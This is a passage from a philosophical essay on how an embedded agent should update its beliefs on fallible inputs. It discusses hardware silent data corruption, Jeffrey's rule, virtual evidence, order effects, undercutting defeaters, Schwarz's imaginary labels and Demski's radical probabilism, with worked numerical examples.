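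Meta (2025) describes silent data corruption as hardware producing wrong results without leaving a detectable trace, often because of a defect in the silicon. According to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*, Meta finds such faults in about one in a thousand silicon devices. In one case, a simple database calculation wrongly returned 0, and rows went missing as a result. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) concludes that reducing such errors requires fault-tolerant software as well as resilient hardware and detection.

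Testing does not reliably find these defects. Meta (2022) reports that tests run alongside normal work can find 70% of its fleet's data corruptions within 15 days, but finding the rest requires tests on machines taken out of production. More recently, *SDCs in the Wild* examined 23 defective GPUs from a ByteDance production cluster and found that standard tests miss over 60% of defective devices. Some faults appear only as a device ages, and many depend on the data it is processing. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that at least ten times as many defective chips reach data centres as published industrial targets allow.

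The wrong values usually don't look wrong, either. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU. Only about 1% of the resulting silent corruptions were infinities or "not a number" values, which a program could easily recognise as suspicious.

These measurements support using the fixed boundary for most purposes. An error rate of one in a billion matters mainly for claims that are about that improbable. If a claim has a prior probability of one in a billion, and the chance of receiving a message that falsely reports it is also one in a billion, receiving the message raises the claim's probability to only about 50%. But the error rate is an average, and machines differ widely. Most will deliver correct messages for years, while a defective one may get the same calculation wrong every time. The one-in-a-thousand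 figure is the share of devices that are faulty, not the chance that any particular message is wrong.

### Modelling one's own faults

Demski objects that an agent using $A^*$ has to include its own senses, wiring and memory in its probability distribution. Its learning guarantees also depend on realizability, so the true pattern of faults has to be among its hypotheses. The commenter replies that the agent already has to model the path from the world to $A$, and that $A^*$ adds only a step or two.

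That reply works when a single error rate is enough to describe the fault. The robot used a rate of 5% without knowing why its circuit fails, but its calculation assumed the same rate with and without a fire. If heat makes the circuit fail 30% of the time during a fire, the message "hot" should raise the probability of a fire to 34%, not 41%. The faults in *SDCs in the Wild* also depend on the data, so an average rate could mislead an agent just when it needs help.

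Sometimes the agent doesn't know which messages are possible. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin, who radios her headquarters. Before the radio gives out, she hears that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the headquarters company's area. To condition on having received this message, she would need a probability for each message headquarters might have sent in each situation. She almost certainly didn't list these possibilities beforehand, and might realize she needed to only after hearing the message.

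The commenter gives a similar example from war, in which an enemy deliberately sends true information about the position of its forces. The recipient can verify the information but has no good model of why the enemy sent it. The commenter grants the wider point that a Bayesian method can fail entirely when none of its hypotheses is true.

The objection identifies a real problem with the view, but conditioning on $A$ would not avoid it. An agent that conditions on $A^*$ may leave out some faults in the circuit, but conditioning on $A$ leaves out all of them because it treats the circuit as infallible.

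### Errors after the boundary

A misreading can still occur inside the inference process, after the new boundary, and leave the robot certain of a false $A^*$. The commenter answers that if a message degrades there, the system is no longer a Bayesian updater. This is correct as a definition, but a robot can't use it to find out whether it is currently a Bayesian updater.

The dogmatic probabilist accepts that the core of the system can fail. He thinks it would be intractable for the core to reason about its own failures, so he relies on redundancy to handle them. The Jeffrey of the dialogue replies that the error-checking must then count as part of the rational machinery. He also suggests a more flexible design, in which each computation carries a degree of confidence and the system repeats it on other machines when the answer matters enough. The dogmatic probabilist responds that ordinary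 Bayesian methods can describe every error-checking procedure he knows of.

He may be right about that. The outputs of three processors are three messages, and an agent can assign a likelihood to each combination. But some component has to receive all three, and the agent takes that component's output as given. Certainty about $A^*$ is therefore an approximation whose accuracy depends on the component's error rate. The approximation may be excellent on healthy hardware, but it isn't guaranteed to identify the input correctly. So the fixed-boundary view reduces the problem but doesn't show that an embedded agent can be infallible about its inputs.

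### Faults that occur together

The calculation for three copies assumed independent errors. Suppose instead that a dip in the power supply corrupts all three copies together 1% of the time, and that the other errors are independent, with each copy still wrong 5% of the time overall. The majority is now wrong about 1.5% of the time, twice as often as before. Adding more copies on the same power supply cannot bring the rate below 1%.

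Real errors do cluster. *Cerberus* (2026), a study of memory protection, reports that modern memory increasingly produces errors in several neighbouring bits at once. In DDR5, a recent type of memory, most errors stay within a region of up to 16 bits per access. In the simulations of Tung and colleagues, single-bit flips made up less than 40% of bit-flip events. A code that can repair only one flipped bit would not correct errors that flip several bits.

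Engineers can design codes for clusters, as *Cerberus* recommends, and put the copies on separate devices with separate power supplies. A manufacturing defect in one chip then leaves the others unharmed, but a design mistake is harder to escape because every chip of that design contains it. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* lists design mistakes among the causes of silent errors, and judges that error-correcting codes and repeated execution are not enough to eliminate these errors. Putting the copies on chips of different designs would help, unless the chips share faulty software or something in the environment can alter all the copies at once, as in Orseau and Ring's examples of altered memories.

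Correlated faults therefore weaken the numerical case for redundancy, but they are no reason to abandon $A^*$. An agent that knows its copies share a power supply can include this in the likelihood of receiving three matching messages.

### Whether the agent needs a boundary

The dogmatic probabilist also argues that a clean boundary is good engineering because it lets an agent reason explicitly about what its sensory messages mean. Otherwise, something else has to set how strongly the agent updates, and there may be no model behind the number. He challenges Jeffrey to specify a system that really has no boundary. A camera supplies virtual evidence (an update specified by likelihood ratios) only if someone has designed it to, and in that case the boundary is at the camera.

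The Jeffrey of the dialogue concedes that the system still turns input into evidence somewhere. But he denies that the agent contains a special class of "sensory" propositions that it treats differently from all others. His argument concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of unfinished reasoning. An agent can change its mind about whether a large number is prime by thinking longer, without receiving any message from outside. The dogmatic probabilist admits that he has no fully Bayesian account of such changes, though he still hopes for one.

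Demski says in the comments that logical uncertainty is his real reason for doubting that every update must be Bayesian, and that telephone calls and similar examples are only illustrations. This limits what his criticism shows about inputs, because an agent might need another rule for the results of its own reasoning and still do best to condition on $A^*$ when a message arrives. Demski likes Jeffrey's idea of doing away with the boundary, but concedes that he has not seen Jeffrey provide a way to do it.

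## Uncertain evidence: Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence

An agent that conditions on the last message it received still treats one proposition as certain. On Jeffrey's view, an experience may shift some of the agent's probabilities without making any proposition certain, and the agent then needs a rule for adjusting the rest. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, says the most familiar occasions for such an update are when we half perceive or half remember something.

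### Jeffrey's rule

In Jeffrey's best-known example, a man inspects a piece of cloth by candlelight. Beforehand, he thinks there is a 30% chance that it is green, a 30% chance that it is blue and a 40% chance that it is violet. It looks green to him, but he can't be sure, and his probabilities change to 70%, 25% and 5%.

Suppose he also wonders whether the cloth came from a certain mill. Call this proposition $A$, and let $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ be the three colours, which form a partition. The axioms of probability require that

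$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \sum_i P_{\text{new}}(A \mid E_i)\,P_{\text{new}}(E_i).$$

The glimpse bears on the colour, but it gives him no new information about which mills produce which colours. His probabilities conditional on each colour should therefore stay as they were, which is the condition of rigidity. Replacing $P_{\text{new}}(A \mid E_i)$ with $P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E_i)$ gives Jeffrey's rule:

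$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E_i)\,P_{\text{new}}(E_i).$$

The man might think the cloth is 80% likely to have come from the mill if it is green, 40% if it is blue and 10% if it is violet. His probability for $A$ is then 40% before the glimpse and $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 0.1$, or 66.5%, after it. If one colour had received a probability of 1, the rule would have reduced to conditionalization.

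A defender of conditionalization would try to condition on a proposition that describes exactly how the cloth looked. Jeffrey doubted that any such proposition is available. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) quotes him as saying that the best we can do is describe how the experience affected the observer's degrees of belief.

Yablo adapts an example from the philosopher Frank Ramsey to show what an agent loses by waiting for certainty. A man has a hazy memory from his fifth birthday, either of falling off a horse or only of being afraid that he would. If he remembers a fall, he fell. If he remembers only the fear, there is a 20% chance that he fell. When he is 55% confident that the memory is of a fall, Jeffrey's rule gives $0.55 \times 1 + 0.45 \times 0.2$, or 64%, as the probability that he fell. As the memory becomes clearer and his confidence rises to 77% and then 99%, this probability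 rises to about 82% and 99%. If he responded only to certainties, it would stay the same until he was certain that he remembered a fall, and then jump to 100%.

### Virtual evidence

Jeffrey's rule takes as its input the probabilities with which the agent ends up. Virtual evidence, a method due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, takes the strength of the evidence instead. The agent assigns each cell a number $\lambda_i$, proportional to how probable the evidence would be if that cell were true. It multiplies its old probabilities by these numbers and then normalises them, dividing by their total so that they add up to 1:

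$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\,P_{\text{old}}(A \wedge E_i)}{\sum_j \lambda_j\,P_{\text{old}}(E_j)}.$$

Only the ratios between the $\lambda_i$ matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive constant doesn't change the update. The update is also rigid, since it multiplies the probability of every outcome inside a cell by the same factor.

Dividing each colour's new probability by its old one gives the ratios behind the candlelight update, which are 56:20:3 for green, blue and violet. Any single update by Jeffrey's rule can be rewritten using such ratios, as long as it doesn't raise a probability from zero.

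The two methods give different results when someone with different prior beliefs gets the same glimpse. Suppose a second observer knows that the shop sells little green cloth, and starts at 10% for green, 30% for blue and 60% for violet. If she applies the ratios 56:20:3, she ends up at about 42%, 45% and 13%. If she had copied the first man's final figures of 70%, 25% and 5%, she would have adopted his prior beliefs along with what he saw by candlelight.

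### When order matters

The same difference explains why the order of two updates can matter. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* uses an example with two propositions, $A$ and $B$, that each have a probability of 50% and tend to be true together. The table gives the probability of each combination in per cent, rounded to one decimal place.

| Update | $A$ and $B$ | $A$ only | $B$ only | Neither | Total for $A$ | Total for $B$ |
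|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Jeffrey's rule: $B$ to 60% | 36 | 16 | 24 | 24 | 52 | 60 |
| Jeffrey's rule: $B$ to 60%, then $A$ to 60% | 41.5 | 18.5 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 61.5 |
| Jeffrey's rule: $A$ to 60%, then $B$ to 60% | 41.5 | 20 | 18.5 | 20 | 61.5 | 60 |
| Virtual evidence: 60:40 for each, in either order | 42.9 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 61.9 | 61.9 |

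Raising $B$ to 60% also raises $A$ to 52%, because the two are correlated. The second update then only has to raise $A$ from 52% to 60%, which also raises $B$ to 61.5%. The proposition updated last ends at exactly 60%.

With virtual evidence, the agent multiplies the probability of each combination by 0.6 or 0.4 for $A$ and by 0.6 or 0.4 for $B$. The product is the same in either order, so the results agree.

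Hartry Field used this fact in a 1978 note on Jeffrey's rule. He restated the rule so that each experience supplies a strength for every cell instead of a final probability. Updates of this kind always commute, meaning their order makes no difference. Carl Wagner's *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) showed more generally that two updates by Jeffrey's rule commute if each multiplies the odds between its cells by the same factors whether it comes first or second, and under mild conditions only then. The updates in the table fail this test because moving $A$ from 50% to 60% multiplies its odds by 1.5, while moving it from 52% to 60% multiplies them by only about 1.38.

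So the two sequences in the table contain evidence of different strengths, even though both use 60% as a target, and it isn't irrational for them to have different results. But the example shows that "raise $A$ to 60%" is a poor description of what an observation contributed.

Ratios can also mislead. If someone who starts at 50% glances at the same cloth ten times by the same candlelight, and multiplies her odds by 60:40 each time, she will end up 98% confident that it is green. This is correct only if the glances are independent given the cloth's colour, which they aren't when the light is the same each time.

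### Learning that the light was coloured

David Christensen (1992) and Jonathan Weisberg (2009) argued that rigidity prevents an agent from taking back an update when it discovers that the experience behind it was unreliable. Epistemologists call such a discovery an undercutting defeater because it removes the reason for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false.

Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* (2014) gives a version with numbers. Sabeen is about to see a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90% confident that the lighting is normal and 10% confident that there is a trick light, which is equally likely to make the cube look red or green whatever its colour. A coin toss decided the cube's colour and a die decided the lighting, so the colour and the lighting are independent.

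The cube looks red. If the lighting is normal, it is red, and if there is a trick light, it is still as likely to be red as not. Sabeen's probability that the cube is red should therefore be $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, or 95%. Then she looks up and sees a trick light, so her probability should fall back to 50%.

Suppose she responds to the look of the cube by applying Jeffrey's rule to the partition of red and green, raising her probability of red to 95%. By rigidity, her probability of a trick light stays at 10% given either colour. Colour and lighting therefore remain independent, so when she discovers the trick light, her probability that the cube is red stays at 95%. Virtual evidence with a ratio of 19:1 gives the same result, and conditionalizing on "the cube is red" leaves her certain of it.

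A robot can have the same problem with its register. If it raises its probability that the register holds "hot" to 95%, and then learns that the circuit that reads the register is broken, it should withdraw the update. But a broken circuit is no evidence about what the register holds, so the robot treated the two as independent before the update. A rigid update on the register's contents preserves that independence, so learning that the circuit is broken leaves the probability at 95%.

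### A finer partition

Wagner (2011) replies in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?* that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a partition for which rigidity fails. Sabeen's case supports this. After she sees the cube, her probabilities should be 90% for a red cube in normal light, 5% for a red cube under a trick light, 5% for a green cube under a trick light, and zero for a green cube in normal light. Her probability of a trick light should therefore fall from 10% to about 5% given that the cube is red, and rise from 10% to 100% given that it is green. Since these conditional probabilities should change, she should not have used a rule that holds them fixed.

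She avoids the problem if she uses the four combinations of colour and lighting as her partition. Her credence in red first rises to 95%. When she learns of the trick light, the two remaining combinations have equal weight, so her credence returns to 50%.

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, gives a reason for choosing the finer partition beyond saving the rule. The inputs to Jeffrey's rule must describe every relevant change that the experience directly made to the agent's beliefs. If an experience directly changes only Sabeen's belief about the colour, then as far as she knows, the change might have come from sight, testimony or clairvoyance. She would have no reason to think that a trick light could undermine it. If she does suspect that her eyes were responsible, the experience has also affected her beliefs about how colour and lighting go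 together, so the partition must cover these too. Huber concludes that the paradox may limit when Jeffrey's rule applies, but that it does not show the rule is invalid.

This reply successfully defends the mathematics, but it is less helpful to an agent that wants to know what to believe. Sabeen must supply the four probabilities herself before the rule applies, and they already determine how far the trick light would undermine her belief. She would also need cells for every other defeater she might discover later. *Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* likewise finds that Weisberg's example does not defeat the rule, but that the problems about order and inputs remain. Jeffrey denied that rigidity always holds, and Bradley argues that because it can fail, conditioning is a tool in the "art of judgment" rather than a valid rule of inference.

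### Hypotheses about the senses

Sabeen can work out the four probabilities if she has a model of how the cube's appearance depends on its colour and the lighting. She then conditions on "the cube appears red", much as the robot conditioned on $A^*$. In normal light a red cube always appears red and a green one never does, and under a trick light either appears red half the time. This leaves a red cube in normal light, with weight 0.45, and a red or green cube under a trick light, with weight 0.025 each. Dividing by their total of 0.5 gives 90%, 5% and 5%, as before.

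Gallow accepts this calculation but thinks it only "moves the bump in the carpet". Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rogue neuroscientist has given Sabeen a drug that makes her a bad judge of how things appear to her. Once she conditions on "the cube appears red", she is certain of it, so learning about the drug can't lower her confidence. A defender could have her condition on "the cube appears to appear red" instead, but some further fault could undermine that too.

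The drug causes a misreading, whereas the trick light is ordinary noise in front of the eye, so the regress about boundaries returns in another form. Each added hypothesis still helps in practice, because it lets the agent recover from one more kind of fault. Gallow claims only that anyone who thinks every such belief can be undermined needs a rule other than conditionalization. He does not try to prove that the series never ends.

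### Evidence that depends on a background theory

His own rule changes what counts as the input. An experience gives the agent a list of pairs, each consisting of a background theory $t_i$ and the evidence $e_i$ that the agent has if the theory is true. Sabeen's list has two entries. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If there is a trick light, she has no evidence about its colour. She conditionalizes separately within each theory and keeps the theories' own probabilities fixed:

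$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = \sum_i P_{\text{old}}(A \mid t_i \wedge e_i)\,P_{\text{old}}(t_i).$$

This again gives 95%, and 50% once she learns of the trick light. It also works for the drug, which, if she has taken it, leaves her with no evidence even about how the cube appears. If she starts out 50% confident that the cube would appear red, she ends at $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.5$, or 99.5%, and would return to 50% if she learned that she had been drugged.

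Conditionalizing instead on the statement "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red" would expose Sabeen to a Dutch book. The statement rules out only a green cube in normal light, so learning it raises her probability of a trick light from 10% to 18%. A green appearance would raise it by the same amount. Before she looks, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for $99 that pays $110 if the lighting is normal. Whichever colour she sees, she then values the ticket at $90, so he buys it back at that price and makes $9.

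The simple form of Gallow's rule never changes the probability of a background theory, but sometimes that probability should change. If the trick light made things look red two-thirds of the time, a red appearance should raise the probability of the trick light to about 13%. Gallow extends the rule so that theories gain or lose probability according to how well they predicted the evidence they agree on, which here is that the cube appeared red.

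Under the simple rule, the final probabilities also depend on the order of the updates. Gallow proposes that the agent keep its original probabilities, combine all the evidence it has received, and apply the rule once to the whole collection. An embedded agent that did this would rely heavily on its records, which can also introduce errors, as in Orseau and Ring's case of altered memories.

Huber points out that both of Gallow's rules are instances of Jeffrey's. Each cell pairs a theory with its evidence being true or false. In the simple version, the agent gives all of a theory's old probability to the cell where its evidence is true. So Gallow keeps Jeffrey's rule and adds a method it lacks for finding the inputs when reliability depends on a background condition.

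The method assumes that the agent starts from the right list of pairs. Gallow concedes that the agent may not always be able to tell which list her experience has given her, and says that she may then fall short of ideal rationality, though perhaps blamelessly.

### Yablo's non-rigid updating

Yablo argues that rigidity can fail even when the agent learns something for certain. Al and Betty each toss a coin, and someone learns $E$, that at least one coin landed heads. Conditionalization raises the probability of two heads from 1/4 to 1/3. That is correct if the news comes from a sign that reads only that the coins did not both land tails.

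But suppose a curtain opens on the left coin, which shows heads, and the observer can't tell whose coin it is. The hidden coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so the probability of two heads is 1/2. She has again learned $E$, but she has also learned something about how $E$ came to be true. Yablo calls the facts that could make a proposition true its truthmakers, which for $E$ are that Al's coin landed heads and that Betty's did. Conditionalizing on $E$ multiplies the probability of each truthmaker, and of their conjunction, by the same factor, however she learned $E$.

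His alternative, active conditioning, applies to the event $O$ of learning $E$. Let $m$ range over everything that this event might have shown the agent, taken as a whole:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = \sum_m P_{\text{new}}(O \text{ showed } m)\,P_{\text{old}}(H \mid O \text{ showed } m).$$

Suppose the curtain opens twice, and each time the observer glimpses a coin lying heads up. She gives a probability of 50% to having seen both coins, 25% to having seen Al's twice and 25% to having seen Betty's twice. If she saw both, both landed heads. If she saw the same coin twice, the other has an even chance of being heads. The probability that both landed heads is therefore $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5$, or 75%. The formula directly uses her uncertainty about which observation she made.

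Jeffrey's cells in the candlelight case are colours of the cloth, whereas Yablo's are hypotheses about what the observation presented, because he thinks an agent can often judge these more directly. When the curtain opens only once, the probability that Al's coin landed heads is 3/4, because there is a 1/2 chance that it is the coin in view and a 1/4 chance that it is the hidden one and also landed heads. Nothing the observer sees looks 75% likely to be Al's coin landing heads, so to supply the 3/4 as an input she would have to do much of the updating before applying the rule.

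A conditionalizer can reply that the observer should have conditioned on "the coin on the left landed heads", which also gives 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern drew the same lesson from the Monty Hall problem. Yablo admits that there is "nothing definitively wrong" with adding the circumstances of learning to the evidence, but objects that the descriptions would often be bafflingly complex and that nobody could say in advance how they bear on $H$. This objection is weak for a single open curtain. It is more persuasive for the two glimpses, where the description would have to include how alike the coins looked and how much time passed between the glimpses.

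Active conditioning is "non-rigid" in that it changes probabilities conditional on $E$, but it keeps the old probabilities conditional on what the observation showed. It therefore still has the form of Jeffrey's rule, on a partition of what the agent's observation could show. This fits Wagner's and Huber's advice to choose the partition carefully.

Yablo goes further and claims that logically equivalent statements can be different evidence. In an example he takes from Stephan Krämer, a doctor tells a patient that her ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is true in exactly the same circumstances as "sprained", but Yablo thinks it should make the patient more confident of a break, for instance by raising its probability from 50% to 75%. Most people would probably react this way. But the difference may not lie in the content of the statement, because the doctor's choice of such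 an odd phrase is also evidence, and Yablo grants that a defender of conditionalization could reply along these lines.

Even if he is right, the agent must still decide how probable it is that its observation showed one thing rather than another. Yablo says there is no algorithm for this decision, although an agent usually knows a good deal about where messages of a given kind come from.

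## What sets the strength of an uncertain update

When the man sees the cloth by candlelight, his probability that it is green rises from 30% to 70%, and Jeffrey's rule determines what he should then think about the mill. But the rule doesn't explain why he should move to 70% rather than 40% or 95%. Philosophers call this the input problem. Rudolf Carnap raised it in letters to Jeffrey in 1957. He had considered a similar rule but gave it up because he couldn't solve it.

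*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, an essay by Wolfgang Schwarz, describes someone who looks at tea leaves and comes to believe that the stock market will soon collapse. If she had no reason to expect a collapse or to think that tea leaves predict one, her new belief is irrational. Yet she can still follow Jeffrey's rule exactly when she adjusts her other beliefs to fit it. Schwarz points out that the rule follows simply from the probability axioms when the conditional probabilities stay fixed, so it doesn't restrict the initial change in belief. Conditionalization does, because if she conditions on how the leaves look, which she had considered irrelevant to the market, her probability of a collapse stays the same.

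### A fixed strength for each experience

The right response to an experience depends partly on what the person already believes, so we can't assign fixed final probabilities to each type of experience, such as 70%, 25% and 5% for the candlelit glimpse. *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018) describes seeing rain through a window. The sight should be less convincing to someone who suspects that a crew is filming a rain scene outside.

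Field's 1978 proposal avoids this difficulty by having an experience multiply the old probabilities by fixed ratios. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that the same experience would then have its full effect every time it occurred, as with the person who became 98% confident after ten identical glances at a cloth. She should have learned more by looking from a different angle than by glancing again from the same place.

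Her probabilities about the cloth aren't enough to make this distinction. Suppose one person is 60% confident of green because of an earlier glimpse, and another is 60% confident because a friend told her. If both now get that same glimpse, it should affect the second person more.

James Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that the strength of an update should also depend on the agent's earlier experiences. Schwarz finds this unattractive because the agent's present beliefs and experience would no longer be enough to determine its next beliefs. He also reports Weisberg's observation that, given Wagner's work on commutativity, Field's proposal seems to be the only systematic solution in which the order of experiences doesn't matter.

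### A robot with labels for its inputs

Schwarz approaches the problem by asking how to design a robot that looks for mushrooms. The robot has an array of light sensors and a database of probabilities for statements about its surroundings. Different scenes can produce the same signal. For example, a red cube in white light can look the same as a white cube in red light.

If the designer made the robot set each scene's probability to how often that scene accompanies the current signal, each new signal would erase what the robot already knew. The robot would consider two scenes equally likely whenever they accompany the signal equally often, even if it had just received strong evidence for one of them.

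A better design stores the probability of each signal given each scene and applies Bayes' theorem. The robot may also need to learn that its sensors behave differently in a new environment, so the designer lets experience change these probabilities too. The robot then simply conditionalizes on the signal.

This seems to require a mushroom-hunting robot to have opinions about electrical events in its own wires. To avoid that, Schwarz adds a set of labels to the robot's probability space, one for each signal it can receive. When signal $S$ arrives, the robot becomes certain of the corresponding label $\rho(S)$ and updates every other proposition $A$:

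$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P_{\text{old}}(A \mid \rho(S)).$$

Schwarz calls these labels "imaginary" propositions, by analogy with imaginary numbers, and calls ordinary propositions about the world "real". Each point in the enlarged space pairs a possible world with a label.

The robot's beliefs about the world then typically change by Jeffrey's rule. The rule applies to a partition of real propositions $E_i$ such that, given any one of them, the label provides no further information about the world. The label changes the probability of each $E_i$ to $P_{\text{old}}(E_i \mid \rho(S))$ and leaves the probabilities conditional on each $E_i$ unchanged. Such a partition always exists if the robot distinguishes only finitely many worlds, because each cell can contain a single world if necessary. The enlarged probabilities therefore supply the new probabilities of the $E_i$, which Jeffrey's rule requires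 but does not determine.

### Looking at the same cloth again

In Schwarz's example, the robot considers a tablecloth equally likely to be red, green or blue. It gives one particular label a probability of 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When it receives that label, its probability of green rises to 1/2, and red and blue fall to 1/4 each.

Suppose the robot looks again from the same place. It expects the same label whatever the colour, with a probability of, say, 95% if the cloth is green and 90% if it isn't. Getting that label again raises the probability of green only to about 51%. Applying the first look's ratio of 2:1:1 every time, as on Field's proposal, would have raised it to 67% after two looks and 99.8% after ten.

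The robot can discount the second look because its probabilities now reflect that it has received this label before. In a fuller version of the model, the labels also carry times, so "this label now" becomes "this label one moment ago". If a robot approaching a wall receives a signal indicating 5 metres and then one indicating 4 metres, it can conclude that the distance has changed without supposing that the first signal was wrong.

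These sensible results depend on the robot's initial probabilities. If those probabilities connected the look of tea leaves with a market collapse, the robot would predict a collapse after seeing the leaves. Schwarz accepts that the axioms allow such a starting point and that rationality requires further constraints. He considers several sources for them, including basic norms of rationality and the objective chance of each scene given a signal, but does not choose between these sources.

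His proposal therefore replaces a separate question about each experience with a single question about which probabilities the agent should start with. Ordinary conditionalization also leaves that question open, so the proposal solves the part of the problem that was specific to Jeffrey's rule.

### Why the labels do not describe the sensor

A label can be a bare tag such as "A" or "B". If engineers gave the robot new light sensors that produced different electrical signals, they would have to change which signal goes with which label, but they might not have to change its database. Even if the robot later learned electrochemistry, its labels would still have no logical connection to the electrical events that produce them.

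Schwarz applies the same idea to the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When someone shows her a red chip without naming its colour, she becomes certain of a label but can't tell which physical state her brain is in.

Schwarz prefers to give labels no truth value. On his account, the probabilities that involve labels record how the robot would change its beliefs about the world. Giving "mushroom, and label A" a higher probability than "no mushroom, and label A" means, roughly, that the robot would favour a mushroom if label A arrived. The robot can safely be certain of a label because the label excludes no possible state of the world, whereas the fixed-boundary view's $A^*$ describes the arrival of a message and can be false. We could instead count a label as true whenever its signal has arrived. The robot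 would then have beliefs about its wiring without recognising them as such.

Schwarz thinks this could explain why sense experience seems so certain. Someone reading indoors seems able to rule out completely that she is having the ordinary sensations of skiing. David Lewis thought that people who believe experiences are brain states must deny that she can. Otherwise, he argued, she could rule out other brain states merely by having an experience, and discoveries about the brain are harder to make than that. Schwarz replies that she rules out the skiing experience by its label, without learning anything about her brain.

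Even if the world were entirely physical, a robot that kept labels and ordinary propositions in one database might similarly conclude that reality had an extra, non-physical dimension that its senses revealed with certainty. Schwarz suggests that the apparent evidence for non-physical consciousness may arise in the same way. He calls his remarks on the role of consciousness speculative, and acknowledges that conscious experience does not simply follow the stimulation of the sense organs, so the certainty people feel may attach to something other than the labels in his model.

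### Whether a boundary returns

This architecture still has a boundary at the point where a signal produces a label. Suppose the heat-sensing robot's register holds "cold", but a faulty circuit produces the label that usually accompanies "hot". On Schwarz's preferred interpretation, the robot has not become certain of anything false. If it allows for the circuit's 5% error rate, its probability of a fire rises to 41%, as it did when the robot conditioned on $A^*$.

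The labels do help with Gallow's example, in which a drug makes Sabeen a bad judge of how things appear to her. She is now certain only of a label, not that the cube appears red. If her initial probabilities allow for the drug, learning that she has taken it can lower her confidence in any claim about the cube or its appearance. She remains certain of the label, which the drug can't undermine because the label isn't a claim about either.

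The labels avoid a false certainty when an input arrives, but the robot still relies on the machinery that processes them, and that machinery can fail. A stray charge might alter a probability in the database, or the robot might update on one label and record another. The robot would then no longer be following the formula. Schwarz's model has no rule for this case because it is an idealisation that real agents only approximate.

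### Updates without a fixed rule

Jeffrey's own answer is that no rule has to determine the strength of an update. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski contrasts this view with the doctrine that every rational change of belief is a conditionalization, which he breaks down into five assumptions:

1. A rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
2. At any one time, its beliefs obey the axioms of probability.
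3. It changes its beliefs only in response to observations, which are propositions it learns.
4. It becomes certain of each observation.
5. Its probabilities conditional on the observation stay the same.

Jeffrey keeps the first two and rejects the others. Giving up certainty alone leads only to Jeffrey's rule. Demski thinks the more important changes are to let beliefs move without an observation and to give up rigidity. An agent may then move from almost any set of probabilities to almost any other, as long as it doesn't raise a probability from zero. He calls updates that change the conditional probabilities "fluid". For example, a mathematician who thinks a claim is false might not know how she would respond to a convincing proof of it until she had examined the proof. Yablo's active conditioning also gives up rigidity on the proposition learned, but it still follows a formula.

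Schwarz objects that this view threatens to reduce rationality to obeying the axioms of probability at each moment. A chemist who sees litmus paper turn red can't rationally draw whatever conclusion she likes. Jeffrey agreed that such norms exist but never gave a general account of them. In Demski's dialogue, Jeffrey replies that epistemology can offer useful advice without reducing that advice to a formula, and that people often can't explain why they changed their minds.

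### What the bookmaker has to know

Radical probabilists still require that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent. The bookmaker who took 4 cents from Condi knew that she would assign 70% to Panama City after learning "Florida". Suppose instead that neither of them knows whether she will move to 70% or 80%. If she moves to 80%, he would have to pay 80 cents to buy back the ticket he sold her for 75. He can refuse, but then whether he profits depends on where the hurricane went.

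Demski concludes that the argument constrains only agents that know in advance how they will update. Such an agent must conditionalize if its evidence will be certain, and must at least make rigid updates if its evidence will be uncertain. A bookmaker who knows more than the agent may still be able to exploit the agent, but this wouldn't show that the agent was irrational.

The defender of conditionalization objects that an artificial agent must have some procedure for updating, and that any formula is predictable. Demski answers that an agent can know its own program and still be unable to predict the result of a long calculation. This answer is convincing for mathematics, but less so for a simple sensor. The robot's register has only two possible contents, and the robot can work out its response to each before it looks. Once it has done so, the argument for rigidity applies. The exception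 is more useful to an agent whose possible inputs are too numerous or complicated to consider beforehand.

### Present belief and expected future belief

Even an agent that can't predict its updates has some expectation about them. Let $P_n$ be its probabilities now, $P_m$ its probabilities at a later time, and $\mathbb{E}_n$ the average according to its present beliefs. Radical probabilism requires that

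$$P_n(X) = \mathbb{E}_n[P_m(X)].$$

Suppose an agent gives $X$ a probability of 50% today but expects its probability tomorrow to average 40%. A bookmaker pays the agent 40 cents for a promise to pay him tomorrow's probability in dollars, so he will get 70 cents if that probability is 70%. He also sells the agent, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if $X$ is true. Tomorrow he collects on the promise and uses that amount to buy back the ticket. He keeps 10 cents whatever the agent comes to believe, so he doesn't need to know how it will update.

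Condi meets this requirement when she conditionalizes. She sees an 80% chance that she will become 75% confident of Panama City and a 20% chance that her confidence will drop to zero, which averages to her present 60%.

Demski suggests that the equation should also hold given any evidence $E$ the agent might receive, so that $\mathbb{E}_n[P_m(H) \mid E] = P_n(H \mid E)$. He does not prove this and thinks it may need further conditions. If he is right, the woman who considers tea leaves irrelevant can't rationally expect that looking at them will make her more confident of a collapse. But she can look and unexpectedly become confident without violating the requirement.

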